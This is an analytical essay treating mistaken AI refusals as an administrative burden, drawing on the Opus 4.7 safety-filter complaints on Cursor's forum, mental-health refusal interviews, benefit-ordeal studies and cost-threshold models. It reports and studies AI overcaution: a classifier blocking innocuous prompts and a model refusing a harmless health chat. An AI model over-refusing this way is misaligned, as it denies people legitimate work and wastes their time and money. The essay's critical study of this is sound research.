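# Who pays for mistaken AI refusals: refusal friction as an administrative burden

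## What a refusal costs the person refused

Developers build AI systems to refuse some requests so that people cannot use them to do things like break into computers or make weapons. The systems also refuse some people who have no such aim. An over-refusal, or mistaken refusal, happens when a system refuses a legitimate request that it should have answered. Refusal friction is a broader term for the time and effort a person spends, and the distress they feel, when an AI system declines a request, gives a weaker answer or sets a condition before answering.

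Economists and scholars of public administration have spent decades studying similar burdens on people who apply for benefits, permits and health care. They ask whether a hurdle keeps out the right people and who else it burdens, and both questions apply to AI refusals.

### A scheduler for an assembly line

In April 2026, programmers trying Anthropic's new AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, began to see a message that their requests violated the company's usage policy. They were using Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, and discussed the problem in a thread on its forum titled *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*. One of them, who was writing a work scheduler for an industrial assembly line, tried "hello!" as a last prompt before giving up and switching to OpenAI's GPT.

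Much of the thread consists of people trying to work out what had gone wrong, and some took it for a bug in Cursor. A member of Cursor's staff explained that the filter belonged to Anthropic and that Cursor could not influence it. Opus 4.7 had stricter safeguards against cyber misuse than Opus 4.6, and the filter read the whole conversation and the code as well as the latest message, which would explain how "hello!" could fail. Even after the staff member's explanation, one user suspected that the trouble arose whenever the model tried to open a file, and another wondered whether Anthropic wanted to lure Cursor's customers to its own products. The explanation would not help the user who wrote the scheduler find which part of it was the problem, and the error record that another user pasted in had an empty field where further information might have gone. In a second thread, *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic)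 Usage Policy Violations*, someone repairing their own code was just as puzzled about what the violation could be.

Others tried explaining their requests. One user, who was building audit tools for surveillance-camera software, was repeatedly blocked for typing "Go ahead." to approve a plan that Opus 4.7 had proposed. The requests went through after the user reviewed the project, restored some forgotten context and wrote a paragraph explaining its purpose. The user thought the block had been right but badly communicated, and felt that the answers improved afterwards. The programmer who had started the thread could not do the same because the prompts were so innocuous that there was nothing to explain. A later contributor to the thread pointed out that every round of rephrasing also used up paid credits.

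Forum threads attract people with a grievance, so they show what a mistaken refusal is like but are weak evidence of how often it happens. The trade outlet SC Media, in *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, reported over 30 complaints on one public bug tracker that April. That figure is a minimum and doesn't show how common the problem is. The problem also extends beyond programming. Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026), in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, tested models on designing interactive stories, with tasks such as dialogue trees and character backstories, and listed overzealous safety filters among the limitations they found.

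The programmers were mostly annoyed, but in more personal conversations a refusal can feel like an accusation. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental health support and interviewed 16 of them, six users and ten professionals. One user had been chatting about how a single drink now tired him more than several did when he was young. The system replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt that the system was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user was angry and sad when he was refused, but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. The sample is tiny, and only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had encountered a refusal.

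### Burden, sludge, red tape and ordeals

Four research traditions have names for this kind of trouble. The most useful here is administrative burden, which Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, define as the experience of policy implementation as onerous. They divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019), in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, separate what the state does from what the citizen experiences. A rule that everyone must fill in a form is a state action, and it becomes a burden only when somebody fills it in. One applicant may finish in minutes, while another worries about the outcome and reads the demand for documents as a sign of mistrust. The three costs apply to AI refusals with little adjustment.

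| Cost | Applying for a benefit | Meeting an AI refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Finding out that a programme exists and what it requires | Working out what set off the refusal and what would get an answer |
| Compliance | Filling in forms, collecting documents, meeting caseworkers | Rewording, restoring context, explaining one's purpose, proving identity, paying for extra attempts |
| Psychological | Stigma, stress, loss of autonomy | Feeling misread, accused or watched |

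The table leaves out the loss suffered by a person who gives up. Someone who abandons a benefit application no longer bears any of the three costs but goes without the money, just as someone who abandons a request goes without the answer. Counting only the effort of people who persist misses this loss.

The term "sludge" comes from behavioural economics. It is the opposite of a "nudge", the term Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had earlier popularised for a small change in how a choice is presented that makes a good decision easier. Thaler first treated sludge as nudging for evil, according to Shahab and Lades (2021) in *Sludge and transaction costs*. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defined it as "excessive or unjustified frictions" that take people's time or money, or frustrate or humiliate them.

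Red tape, an older concept, means rules that remain in force and take effort to comply with but do not serve their intended purpose. *Measuring Administrative Friction* (Atzori, 2025), which compares the definitions, takes this one from the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman. An ordeal is a burden that applicants must bear to qualify for a benefit, on the theory that people with little need for the benefit will drop out. The next section examines whether they do.

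Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan (2022) wrote *Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red tape, Oh My!* as a guide for researchers who kept confusing the four concepts. It compares them by objectivity, distributive effects, object and domain, and deliberate design. Whether a rule is red tape depends on whether it works, which an outsider can in principle check, while a burden depends on what a particular person experiences. Research on burdens developed around the state, and sludge also covers shops and subscriptions. Ordeals are deliberate, but burdens and sludge can build up without anyone intending them. In *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, Moynihan describes a disagreement about whom hurdles affect most. The ordeal model predicts that they sort people by need, while burden researchers expect them to be hardest on people short of health, education or time.

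Under Sunstein's definition, calling a refusal "sludge" presupposes that it is excessive. Atzori counts identity checks against fraud as justified friction and reserves "sludge" for requirements such as delivering in person what could be sent electronically. But Frolov (2026) argues in *Sludge, transaction benefits, and cognitive institutions* that sludge can be justified and even beneficial. The term "burden" avoids this dispute because a burden can be worth imposing.

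Frolov also notes that sludge researchers usually don't count outright bans as sludge. Some refusals are bans in this sense, since no rewording or proof will get past them. A person who knew that immediately would still go without the answer but would lose very little time. Much of the friction in the Cursor threads came from users not knowing whether the block was a ban, a misunderstanding or a software fault.

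### Four forms of refusal

The oldest form is a refusal trained into the model. Developers reward the model for declining certain kinds of request, and it then writes the refusal itself in the conversation, where the person can argue back, add context and perhaps get a different reply. Tang and colleagues count both hard refusals, such as "I can't help with that", and soft ones, which steer to another topic. Soft refusals have their own learning cost, since a user may not notice them. One of the people they interviewed preferred hard refusals for this reason.

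A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that screens requests, or answers as they are generated, and blocks those it scores as too risky. Anthropic's filter in the Cursor case worked this way. A blocked user gets a standard message and can change the input and try again, but cannot ask the classifier what triggered the block.

With fallback, the system passes a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Cursor's staff suggested doing this manually when they told users to go back to Opus 4.6. Fallback gives people an answer, but a worse one, and if nobody tells them about the switch, they may blame the poor result on their own question.

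Finally, a refused user may have to prove that their work is legitimate. Cursor's staff pointed people with legitimate security or research projects to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, through which users can apply to have some restrictions lifted. Applying is a compliance cost that users bear only once if all goes well, but according to SC Media, some complained that the filter failed to recognise exemptions Anthropic had already approved.

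### Two kinds of mistake and one threshold

A classifier can mistakenly block a harmless request (a false positive) or let through a harmful one (a false negative). Typically, the classifier gives each request a risk score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses.

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. With a high threshold, the classifier blocks 70 of the harmful requests and 200 of the harmless ones. If the developer lowers the threshold, it blocks 95 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones. False negatives fall from 30 to 5, but false positives rise tenfold. The classifier still blocks only 2% of harmless requests, but more than 95% of the requests it blocks are now harmless, because harmful requests are so rare.

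A classifier that separates the two groups more cleanly can reduce both kinds of mistake, while moving the threshold reduces one kind and increases the other. Outsiders can't easily tell which a company has done. The change between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, for example, might have been a lower threshold, a retrained classifier or both.

How low should the threshold go? Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $H$ the harm done by answering a harmful request, and $C$ the cost of refusing a harmless one. If blocking really prevents the harm, it is the better choice whenever $pH > (1-p)C$, which is the same as

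$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If the harm $H$ from answering a harmful request is 999 times the harm from refusing a harmless one, the system should block any request with more than a one in a thousand chance of being harmful. This is the simplest argument for wide blocking. $H$ could be far larger if the result is a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. A developer may therefore deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, called a safety margin.

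The formula gives the right threshold only if the developer counts all of $C$, most of which falls on users. A developer that notices only a tenth of $C$ will set the threshold at about a tenth of the right probability and block too much, even without ill will.

### Whether a private company owes anyone an answer

The comparison with benefit offices has an obvious weak point. Christensen and colleagues define burdens as costs that people experience in public settings. People have rights in those settings. A family that qualifies for food stamps, for example, has a legal claim to them and cannot get them from a competing government. The scheduler's author moved to a competitor, having no such claim on Opus 4.7. One contributor to the thread recommended switching to a provider that balances safety and individual liberty differently.

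Part of this objection fails because the sludge literature has always covered private firms. Its stock examples include subscription traps and awkward cashback rules, and nobody has a constitutional right to a rebate. Brennan-Marquez and Maher (2025) go further in *Micro-Costs*, arguing that small demands on attention, imposed on nearly everyone all the time, together lead to worse decisions and more inequality, and that the law has essentially ignored these demands. Losing time burdens a person whether or not they had a right to the service.

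Switching products may not help a person who has been refused, because a few companies make the strongest models and many other products run on them. A customer of Cursor, for example, can be subject to a filter that Cursor does not control. Switching also requires knowing which model will answer. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals across several models and found that they differed by topic and changed over time without documentation. GPT-4.1 refused most often on political figures, while its successor, GPT-5, refused most often on abortion. Another model may well answer, but the person can find out only by trying it, and the result may be different a month later.

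Some people also have far more to lose by leaving. A programmer can take the code elsewhere, but one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees manages a disability partly by talking to a chatbot. This lets her save her energy for the people in her life, and she said that without it she would just be more alone. Dependence like this creates no legal entitlement, but it makes "use something else" poor advice.

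The objection still holds on entitlement. A benefits office that turns away an eligible family has withheld something it owed them, and it must justify that. An AI company may decline a whole subject without wronging anyone, and the harm it is guarding against would often fall on third parties who never agreed to bear it. A complaint against the company therefore has to rest on something narrower than the existence of friction, such as friction that doesn't improve safety, or credits spent on getting past the company's own mistake. The line between private and public responsibility may also move. Tang and colleagues note that incidents including the deaths of users have already led to legislation on AI and mental health. Where a law pushes a company to refuse, the state shares responsibility for the burden.

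## Who drops out when applying gets harder

Officials handing out benefits cannot see how badly an applicant needs them, just as AI developers cannot see what a user intends. Both may hope that an ordeal, meaning a burdensome process, will screen out some of the people they don't want to serve. Economists worked out the case for ordeals in welfare programmes in the 1980s. Researchers have since tested it on disability benefits, food aid, cash transfers and eyeglasses, with mixed results.

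### The case for an ordeal

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, consider a government that wants to help people with low earning power but can see only what people earn. A capable person, whom they call an impostor, could work less, report a low income and collect the benefit. A rule that hurts impostors a lot can be worth having even if it hurts the intended recipients a little, because the government can then pay a larger benefit without attracting more impostors.

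An ordeal is the extreme case, a burden that produces nothing of value to anyone. Suppose that a benefit is worth 100 units of well-being to one applicant and 10 to another, and that qualifying for it reduces either applicant's well-being by 11 units. The second stays away because applying would leave them worse off, while the first applies and gains 89 units overall. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that the demeaning tests and tedious procedures of real programmes might work like this. They also suggested that requiring menial work would place little burden on people with few alternatives while deterring people with better ones.

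Both applicants in this example face the same ordeal, which separates them because one has much more to gain. An ordeal works better still if it is less of a burden for those who gain more. Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, but Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans, would cover her care only if she stayed in hospital. President Reagan had the rule waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept the exception but defend the rule, because most seriously ill people would choose the hospital anyway and so lose nothing under it. They also concede that any workable set of restrictions will let in some impostors and turn away some of the people it was meant to help.

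How easily can the sorting go wrong? Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied applications for disability benefits in the United States, and their appendix contains a small model in which an ordeal can work either way. The model has two types of people, those able to work and those unable to. For type $i$, let $u_i^b$ be the value of receiving benefits, $u_i^w$ the average value of working and $c_i$ the cost of applying. Individuals also differ in their taste for work, $\varepsilon$, which is spread evenly over a range of width $R$. A person applies if

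$$u_i^b - c_i \ge u_i^w + \varepsilon.$$

If an ordeal increases the burden of applying by $\Delta c_i$ for type $i$, a share $\Delta c_i / R$ of that type stops applying. The ordeal therefore improves targeting if it adds more burden for people who can work than for people who can't, and worsens it in the opposite case.

People who could be earning a good wage lose more income by spending an hour in a queue, so time-consuming applications should mostly deter people who can work. Complicated paperwork may instead mostly deter people who can't work, if they also find forms harder. Even with time-consuming applications, it is unclear who will be deterred most. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* that time spent applying costs the rich more money but may reduce the well-being of the poor more.

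### When Social Security offices closed

The US Social Security Administration runs two large disability programmes, and its local field offices help people apply. Examiners at separate state offices decide whether applicants are disabled, so when a field office closes, applying gets harder but the medical standard stays the same.

Deshpande and Li studied 118 office closings. They compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later, and measured how the gap between the two changed after a closing. The later group is a good comparison because its offices would also close.

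Applications fell by 10% in the surrounding areas, and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The average application's chance of success therefore dropped by about 7% (0.84 divided by 0.90 is 0.93). Many of the people who gave up would have qualified. If the closings had mainly deterred people with weak claims, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of applications. The effect of the closings lasted for at least two years.

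In its summary of the study, the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reports that applications fell by 14% among people who had dropped out of high school, 7% among high school graduates and 5% among college graduates. They also fell more among people with low earnings. By severity, the fall was largest for medium-severity conditions, at 34%, compared with about 3% for the most severe, 17% for the next category and 5% for the mildest.

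Deshpande and Li use another short model to explain why people with moderately severe conditions drop out most. A person applies if $p(b - w) > \eta$, where $p$ is the chance of approval, $b$ the benefit, $w$ what the person could earn by working and $\eta$ the cost of applying. People with very severe conditions are likely to win approval and can earn little, so they keep applying when $\eta$ rises. People with mild conditions who consider applying tend to have few skills, so they can't earn much either, and the benefit is worth a lot to them. People in between are less likely to be approved than the first group and could earn more than the second, so they drop out first.

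Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices, 42% to other burdens of switching offices, and only 4% to the drive to the nearest open office, which took ten minutes longer. Congestion matters more than distance partly because people contact field offices more by phone than in person, and a busy office is slow for callers too.

The delays look too small to explain the result. Walk-in waits grew by about five minutes, and applications took about three days longer to process. Deshpande and Li calculate that the people who gave up were behaving as if their time were worth $100 an hour. Many of them had low earnings, so the lost time was probably not their only reason for giving up. Some may have been confused, or wrongly expected to fail.

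Moynihan argues that the larger fall among less educated people is what burden research predicts, and that economists should treat it as evidence against the ordeal model rather than as a puzzle.

Whether the closings did harm overall depends on who the benefits are meant for. Deshpande and Li estimate that, by the government's standard of eligibility, the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. The harm is smaller under stricter standards, and the closings become a net gain if only people with the most severe conditions deserve support, because few of those people stopped applying.

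### A work requirement for food aid

A work rule in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food aid programme once called food stamps, has provided a more direct test of Nichols and Zeckhauser's suggestion about menial work. The rule requires many childless adults to work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Those who don't can receive aid for only three months in any three years. The government suspended the rule after the 2008 financial crisis, and states brought it back county by county during the 2010s.

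Cai, Kim and Leung (2026), in *Screening Out the Needy*, used this staggered return to measure the rule's effects. They followed 347,000 childless adults aged 45 to 55 in five states and used a method called triple differences. The rule applied only to people under 50, so they started with the change in participation among people aged 45 to 49 in counties where the rule had returned. They subtracted the change among people aged 50 to 55 in the same counties, which removes anything that affected a whole county, such as a factory opening. Then they subtracted the same difference between age groups in counties where the rule was still suspended, in case participation was changing differently in the two groups anyway.

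The rule reduced participation by 4.4 percentage points, or 7%. It had no detectable effect on employment, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.2 percentage points. Without the last subtraction, employment seems to rise by 1.4 points, but the two age groups were already diverging before the rule came back.

The people who left were poorer, on average, than those who stayed. Participation fell by 6.5 points among people on the maximum benefit, who have the lowest incomes, and by 2.2 points among everyone else. The share of participants who had recently worked did not change detectably, so the rule did not disproportionately remove people without jobs.

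The size of the effect varies a good deal from state to state. An earlier study of Virginia found a 37% fall in participation. Cai and colleagues could not establish why the states differ so much, but one reason may be that a higher minimum wage makes the requirement easier to meet.

### Obstacles that sorted better

Some ordeals screen out people who need the benefit less, as the theory predicts. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with an Indonesian programme that gives cash to poor families. In some villages, people had to apply before an official checked their assets. In others, officials went to people's homes and automatically enrolled those who passed the same check. Beneficiaries were substantially poorer in the villages that required an application, because better-off households were less likely to apply. Making people travel farther to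 apply did not improve the targeting further.

*Ordeal Mechanisms, Information and the Cost-effectiveness of Subsidies* (Sylvia, Ma and colleagues, 2015) tested an ordeal on short-sighted children in 251 primary schools in rural China. About 3,200 of the children examined needed glasses. Some schools had free glasses delivered, while at others each child got a voucher for free glasses from a shop in the county seat, on average 33 kilometres away. When staff made surprise visits seven months later, children were not wearing about 63% of the delivered glasses, compared with about 52% in the voucher schools. At least as many children were wearing glasses in the voucher schools as in the delivery schools, so the trip seems to have reduced waste without reducing use.

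The ordeal didn't sort children by need, although this result makes it look like a success. Neither the strength of a child's eyesight nor the family's wealth predicted whether the family collected the glasses. Distance did predict it, and children in the farthest fifth of homes were 21 percentage points less likely to own glasses than those in the nearest fifth.

In the study by Sylvia and colleagues, about three-quarters of parents believed that glasses make eyesight worse, and half of the schools received a film, cartoons and a parents' meeting to correct such beliefs. Free delivery with this information got the most children wearing glasses. It cost 1,714 yuan for each additional child wearing them, compared with 2,713 yuan for vouchers alone. To match it, the ordeal would have had to screen out nearly half of the children without losing any who would have worn the glasses. Sylvia and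 colleagues estimate that this would require a journey of 181 kilometres, which would cost families more than buying glasses.

Removing obstacles can also bring in people who need help less. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food aid but did not receive it. They sent one group a letter about the programme, sent another a letter that also offered help in applying, and sent a third group nothing. After nine months, 11% of those sent only the information had enrolled, compared with 18% of those also offered help and 6% of those sent nothing. People who enrolled because of the letters or the help had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled unprompted, so the obstacles had been keeping out people with somewhat less need. But about 70% of the people who received a letter never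 called, and they looked needier than those who did.

Who an obstacle screens out depends on who was already close to giving up, which is hard to know without measuring it. Applying for food aid involves plenty of paperwork, yet making it easier to apply in Pennsylvania brought in people who were less needy. These results therefore don't fit a simple rule that paperwork sorts applicants badly and demands on their time sort them well.

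### Whether the people who give up lose anything

So far, we have called an ordeal bad if it turns away the wrong people. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo argue that this isn't enough to condemn it, because how well an ordeal targets people has no general relationship to its effect on social welfare.

Their reasoning starts with someone who barely finds it worth applying. Suppose food aid is worth $100 a month to a person and getting it takes $99 worth of effort. If the effort rises by $2, the person gives up and is $1 worse off. This loss is tiny however poor the person is, because the aid was barely worth the effort before. The government saves the whole benefit, while everyone who stays in the programme bears the extra $2 of effort. A small increase in effort is therefore worthwhile if the savings exceed the added burden on those who stay, and it hardly matters who leaves.

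Cai and colleagues take this logic to an extreme by considering a hypothetical government that cares only about the poorest people, and a rule that drives all of them out of the programme without affecting anyone else. Under the standard calculation, the rule is still an improvement, because the government saves money and the people who left were nearly indifferent about whether to stay.

Some people who drop out lose much more than the effort they avoid. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo show that people who underestimate what a benefit is worth to them may give up something valuable to avoid a small hassle. They also show that a large obstacle drives out people for whom the benefit was well worth the original effort. Cai and colleagues add people who can't comply at all, such as those who can't find 80 hours of work, get a training place or document an exemption. These people lose access without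 having chosen to give it up, and their loss is the full benefit minus the trouble of claiming it.

Cai and colleagues estimate the cost under both views. They assume that each person who stays spends two hours a month on the work requirement, and they value that time at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Counting only the people who stay, the rule costs participants $1.27 for every dollar the government saves. Adding the losses of those who leave raises this to $2.19.

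The figure of two hours a month is a guess, because Cai and colleagues found no study that had measured the time. At one hour a month, the cost per dollar saved is $0.63 without the leavers and $1.56 with them, so the rule looks worthwhile only if the leavers are not counted. The calculation also assumes that every leaver was unable to comply. If some were nearly indifferent, their share of the loss disappears, but at one hour a month the rule would still cost more than it saved unless about 60% of the leavers were nearly indifferent.

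### Carrying the argument over to refusals

Refusal friction works like an ordeal when a user can get past it by rewording a request, explaining a purpose or trying again. It differs from an ordeal in food aid, where the government saves money whenever someone gives up, whether or not they deserved the aid. When a legitimate user gives up on an AI system, the developer saves only a little computing power and nobody becomes safer, so the gain has to come from preventing harm by other users who give up.

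Friction may also deter the wrong users. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, an ordeal screens out impostors because the intended recipient has 100 units to gain and the impostor has 10. With AI refusals, the person misusing the system may have more to gain. A student might value an answer at a few dollars, while a thief who expects to steal thousands will put up with an afternoon of refusals. Rewording a prompt is also probably easier for a practised attacker than for someone meeting a refusal for the first time. Proof of identity looks more promising as an ordeal because it makes a criminal easier to trace, but some people may lack the right documents.

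An invented example shows how much the effect of friction depends on who gives up. Suppose a system flags 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 are legitimate, and adds friction to all of them. Among the legitimate users, 20% give up, and each loses a task worth $5. The other 80% persist, at a cost of $2 each in time and annoyance. Among the harmful users, 30% give up.

The 1,980 legitimate users who give up lose $9,900 between them, and the 7,920 who persist spend $15,840. The total is $25,740. Since friction has deterred 30 harmful attempts, it breaks even if each of those would have done $858 of harm. If only 10% of harmful users give up, the same cost buys 10 deterred attempts and the break-even figure is $2,574. In general, friction is worthwhile if

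$$H > \frac{N_L\,[\,gV + (1-g)k\,]}{d\,N_M},$$

where $H$ is the average harm averted per deterred attempt, $N_L$ and $N_M$ are the numbers of legitimate and harmful requests, $g$ and $d$ are the shares of each that people abandon, $V$ is the value of a lost task and $k$ is the cost of persisting.

Abandoning a $5 task to avoid $2 of effort would be odd, so the example assumes that the people who give up see no way past the refusal or wrongly expect to fail, like the programmer on Cursor's forum who had nothing to explain. If they were all nearly indifferent between continuing and giving up, as in the standard theory, their losses would be negligible and the break-even figure would fall from $858 to $528.

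Here too, friction can worsen targeting and still raise welfare. If 10% of harmful users and 20% of legitimate ones give up, the harmful share of the remaining requests rises from 1% to 1.12%, which is worse targeting by the usual definition. The friction is still worth having if each harmful attempt it deters would have done more than $2,574 of damage.

### A small chance of catastrophe

If one harmful attempt in a million led to a disaster costing $10 billion, the expected harm of each attempt would rise by $10,000, far above both break-even figures. At one in ten million, it would rise by $1,000, which is enough to justify the friction if 30% of harmful users give up but not, by itself, if only 10% do. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities with much confidence, so a developer who takes the worst case seriously can defend a lot of friction, even if nearly everyone it burdens is harmless.

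This defence assumes that the attempts that friction deters are as dangerous as the attempts it doesn't deter. Somebody planning a catastrophe is likely to be more determined than somebody making a casual attempt. If everyone capable of causing the disaster is among the 70 who persist, friction does nothing to prevent it, and the developer can't count the $10,000. How harmful users respond to obstacles is an empirical question.

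An absolute ban works even if nobody would give up. If the system refuses all 10,000 requests and makes clear that retrying is useless, every legitimate user loses a task worth $5, but nobody spends $2 persisting.

| | Friction, 30% of harmful users give up | Friction, 10% give up | Absolute block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks lost | 1,980 | 1,980 | 9,900 |
| Cost to legitimate users | $25,740 | $25,740 | $49,500 |
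| Harmful attempts stopped | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Break-even harm per attempt stopped | $858 | $2,574 | $495 |

Blocking costs legitimate users almost twice as much as friction, but it breaks even at a lower level of harm because it stops every harmful attempt. With these numbers, friction is never the best choice. The system should answer the requests if the average harm is below $495 and block them if it is above. At an expected harm of $10,000 per attempt, blocking averts $1 million of harm for $49,500, which is the argument in dollars for a wide safety margin.

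The block looks this good partly because the example assumes that harmful users can't get the same answer elsewhere. If half of them get it from another model, the block's break-even figure doubles to $990. If friction separated harmful users from legitimate ones better, so that 80% of harmful users and only 5% of legitimate ones gave up, it would break even at $266. Moving from there to a full block would cost another $1,411 for each of the last 20 harmful attempts it prevented.

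The break-even points also depend on the value of the legitimate work. If each lost task were worth $50 instead of $5, friction would break even at $3,828 and the block at $4,950. Friction's figure is lower because four out of five legitimate users still finish their tasks.

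## Whether obstacles stop people who mean harm

The break-even example assumed that 10% or 30% of harmful users give up when they meet friction, but neither figure comes from data. Researchers have measured the effects of small obstacles that governments and websites put in the way of people making methamphetamine, people at risk of suicide and people searching for child abuse material. The suicide research is relevant because it shows how a small obstacle can affect an impulsive act, although people at risk of suicide are not offenders.

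### Cold medicines and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and a key ingredient of methamphetamine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain it. Shops had to keep the packets out of customers' reach and limit how much each customer could buy. Most of these states also made buyers show identification, and 24 made shops keep a log of purchases. A federal law imposed similar rules nationwide during 2006.

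The states acted at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares the change in each state after its law took effect with the change over the same months in states without one. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine labs that police discovered by 36% and the labs' total production capacity by about 26%. The true fall in the number of labs may have been larger, because some officers visited people whose names kept appearing in the purchase logs, which probably helped them find more of the labs that remained.

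Consumption hardly changed. The share of workers who tested positive for amphetamines in workplace drug tests stayed almost exactly the same, and the data rule out a change of more than about a tenth. Hospital tests and drug arrests, which give less precise estimates, also showed no clear change. The price stayed close to $49 a gram.

Dobkin and colleagues think that methamphetamine from elsewhere, especially Mexico, replaced what the closed labs had made. Officials seized 19% more of it at the Mexican border in 2006 than in 2004. But even if nothing had replaced the lost supply, consumption could not have fallen far. By one official estimate, American labs with a capacity of under ten pounds supplied 35% of the methamphetamine used in the country in 2004, so losing 26% of that would have cut the national supply by only about 9%. Drug tests would also miss people who merely used less, because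 the tests detect any use in the past few days.

Closing labs was useful in itself because they produce toxic waste. A preliminary paper by D'Este (2015), *Drugs and Crime in the US*, also links the laws to a fall of 8% to 16% in property and violent crime. But according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013), the US government's audit office found that lab incidents had begun rising again, partly because groups of people were pooling small, legal purchases of pseudoephedrine.

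Methamphetamine producers had adapted to regulation before. Federal law had regulated their ingredients since 1988, one form at a time, and after each new rule they moved to a form that was still unregulated, which is how they came to use cold medicines. A government crackdown on ingredients in mid-1995 had more effect, at least for a while, because producers suddenly lost a large part of their supply and needed time to find another. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the crackdown tripled the price of methamphetamine and reduced its purity from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved.

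The later restrictions also applied to people buying medicine for a cold. Dobkin and colleagues estimated the fall in labs to the nearest percentage point, but wrote that the burden on legitimate buyers and shops "has yet to be fully characterized". *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* notes that Oregon began to require a prescription in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010. This increased the burden on some buyers, who might have to see a doctor about a blocked nose.

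### Smaller packs of painkillers

In September 1998, the British government limited packs of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. People often overdose on impulse, using whatever is already in the house, and the government hoped smaller packs would reduce deaths.

*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) compares deaths in England and Wales after the law reduced pack sizes, up to the end of 2009, with the number expected if the earlier trend had continued. It estimates 17 fewer suicides and probable suicides by paracetamol each quarter, or 765 over the 45 quarters, a fall of 43%. If deaths would have levelled off without the law instead of continuing to rise, the estimated fall is 35%.

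The law seems to have worked by making overdoses less harmful rather than by preventing them. The number of people who came to hospital in England after a non-fatal paracetamol overdose did not fall, but the same research group had earlier found that the overdoses became smaller. Fallback to a weaker model could work in a similar way for AI, since a harmful user who carries on gets weaker help.

Some researchers doubt that the law caused the fall in deaths. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007) discusses an analysis by Morgan and colleagues, who found that deaths fell from 212 a year to 154 but saw little evidence that the law was responsible. Deaths from other kinds of poisoning were also falling, and researchers in Scotland found that the law had no effect there. Hawton and colleagues adjusted for the fall in other poisonings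 and got nearly the same result. But when they moved the starting date back nine months, to when smaller packs first appeared, the sudden drop in 1998 disappeared from their analysis, though the overall reduction remained.

People could also have switched to other methods. Hawton and colleagues could not estimate how many did, but suicides by all methods fell gradually over the period, which makes large-scale switching unlikely. They also did not estimate the inconvenience to ordinary buyers, who have to go back to the shop a little more often. This friction is mild, because buyers don't have to explain why they want the tablets or prove who they are.

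### Warnings to people searching for abuse material

From February 2021, Pornhub users in the United Kingdom who searched for a term that the site associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning that such material was illegal. The warning directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline for people worried about their own behaviour. In March 2022, the site added a simple chatbot that offered the same help. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, analysed what users did next.

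Over the year from May 2022, about 2.2 million browsing sessions included at least one warning. Nearly 82% of these included only one, and about 0.15% continued past seven. Scanlan and colleagues take the single-warning sessions as a sign that most people stopped. This probably overstates the warnings' effect. Somebody who typed an ambiguous term by accident would also see one warning and not repeat the search. The same person could also return on another device, or in a private browser window, and be counted as a new session.

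Some evidence suggests a deterrent effect. In sessions with only one warning, it tended to come early, as it would if warnings put people off further searches, but people may also search first for what they came for. The site switched the chatbot off for four weeks in the summer of 2023, which allows a comparison between three Julys. Flagged terms made up 0.101% of searches in July 2021, when there was only a warning, 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot running, and 0.088% in July 2023, with the chatbot off. The chatbot may have deterred a few searches, but the share of flagged searches was falling over the whole period, and the site had changed the wording of the warning shortly before the last comparison. The data begin after the original warning was introduced, so they can't be used to measure its effect.

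The researchers also had no way of seeing whether people left for a different site or the dark web. In 37% of the sessions with a warning, a flagged search was the first thing the user did on the site. These users made far fewer searches than the others but watched a similar number of the site's legal videos.

The warnings reached few people who wanted help. The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, and users clicked through to the helpline's website 490 times. Staff identified 68 calls and chats that the warning or chatbot had probably prompted. Several callers had seen a single warning and were terrified that they were on a police watch list. Others only wanted to know how to get rid of the warning. One person typed to the chatbot that they had searched for the word "child" by accident and couldn't get off the page. A mistaken warning can cause someone in this position great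 distress, but more than 99.8% of sessions on the site never triggered one.

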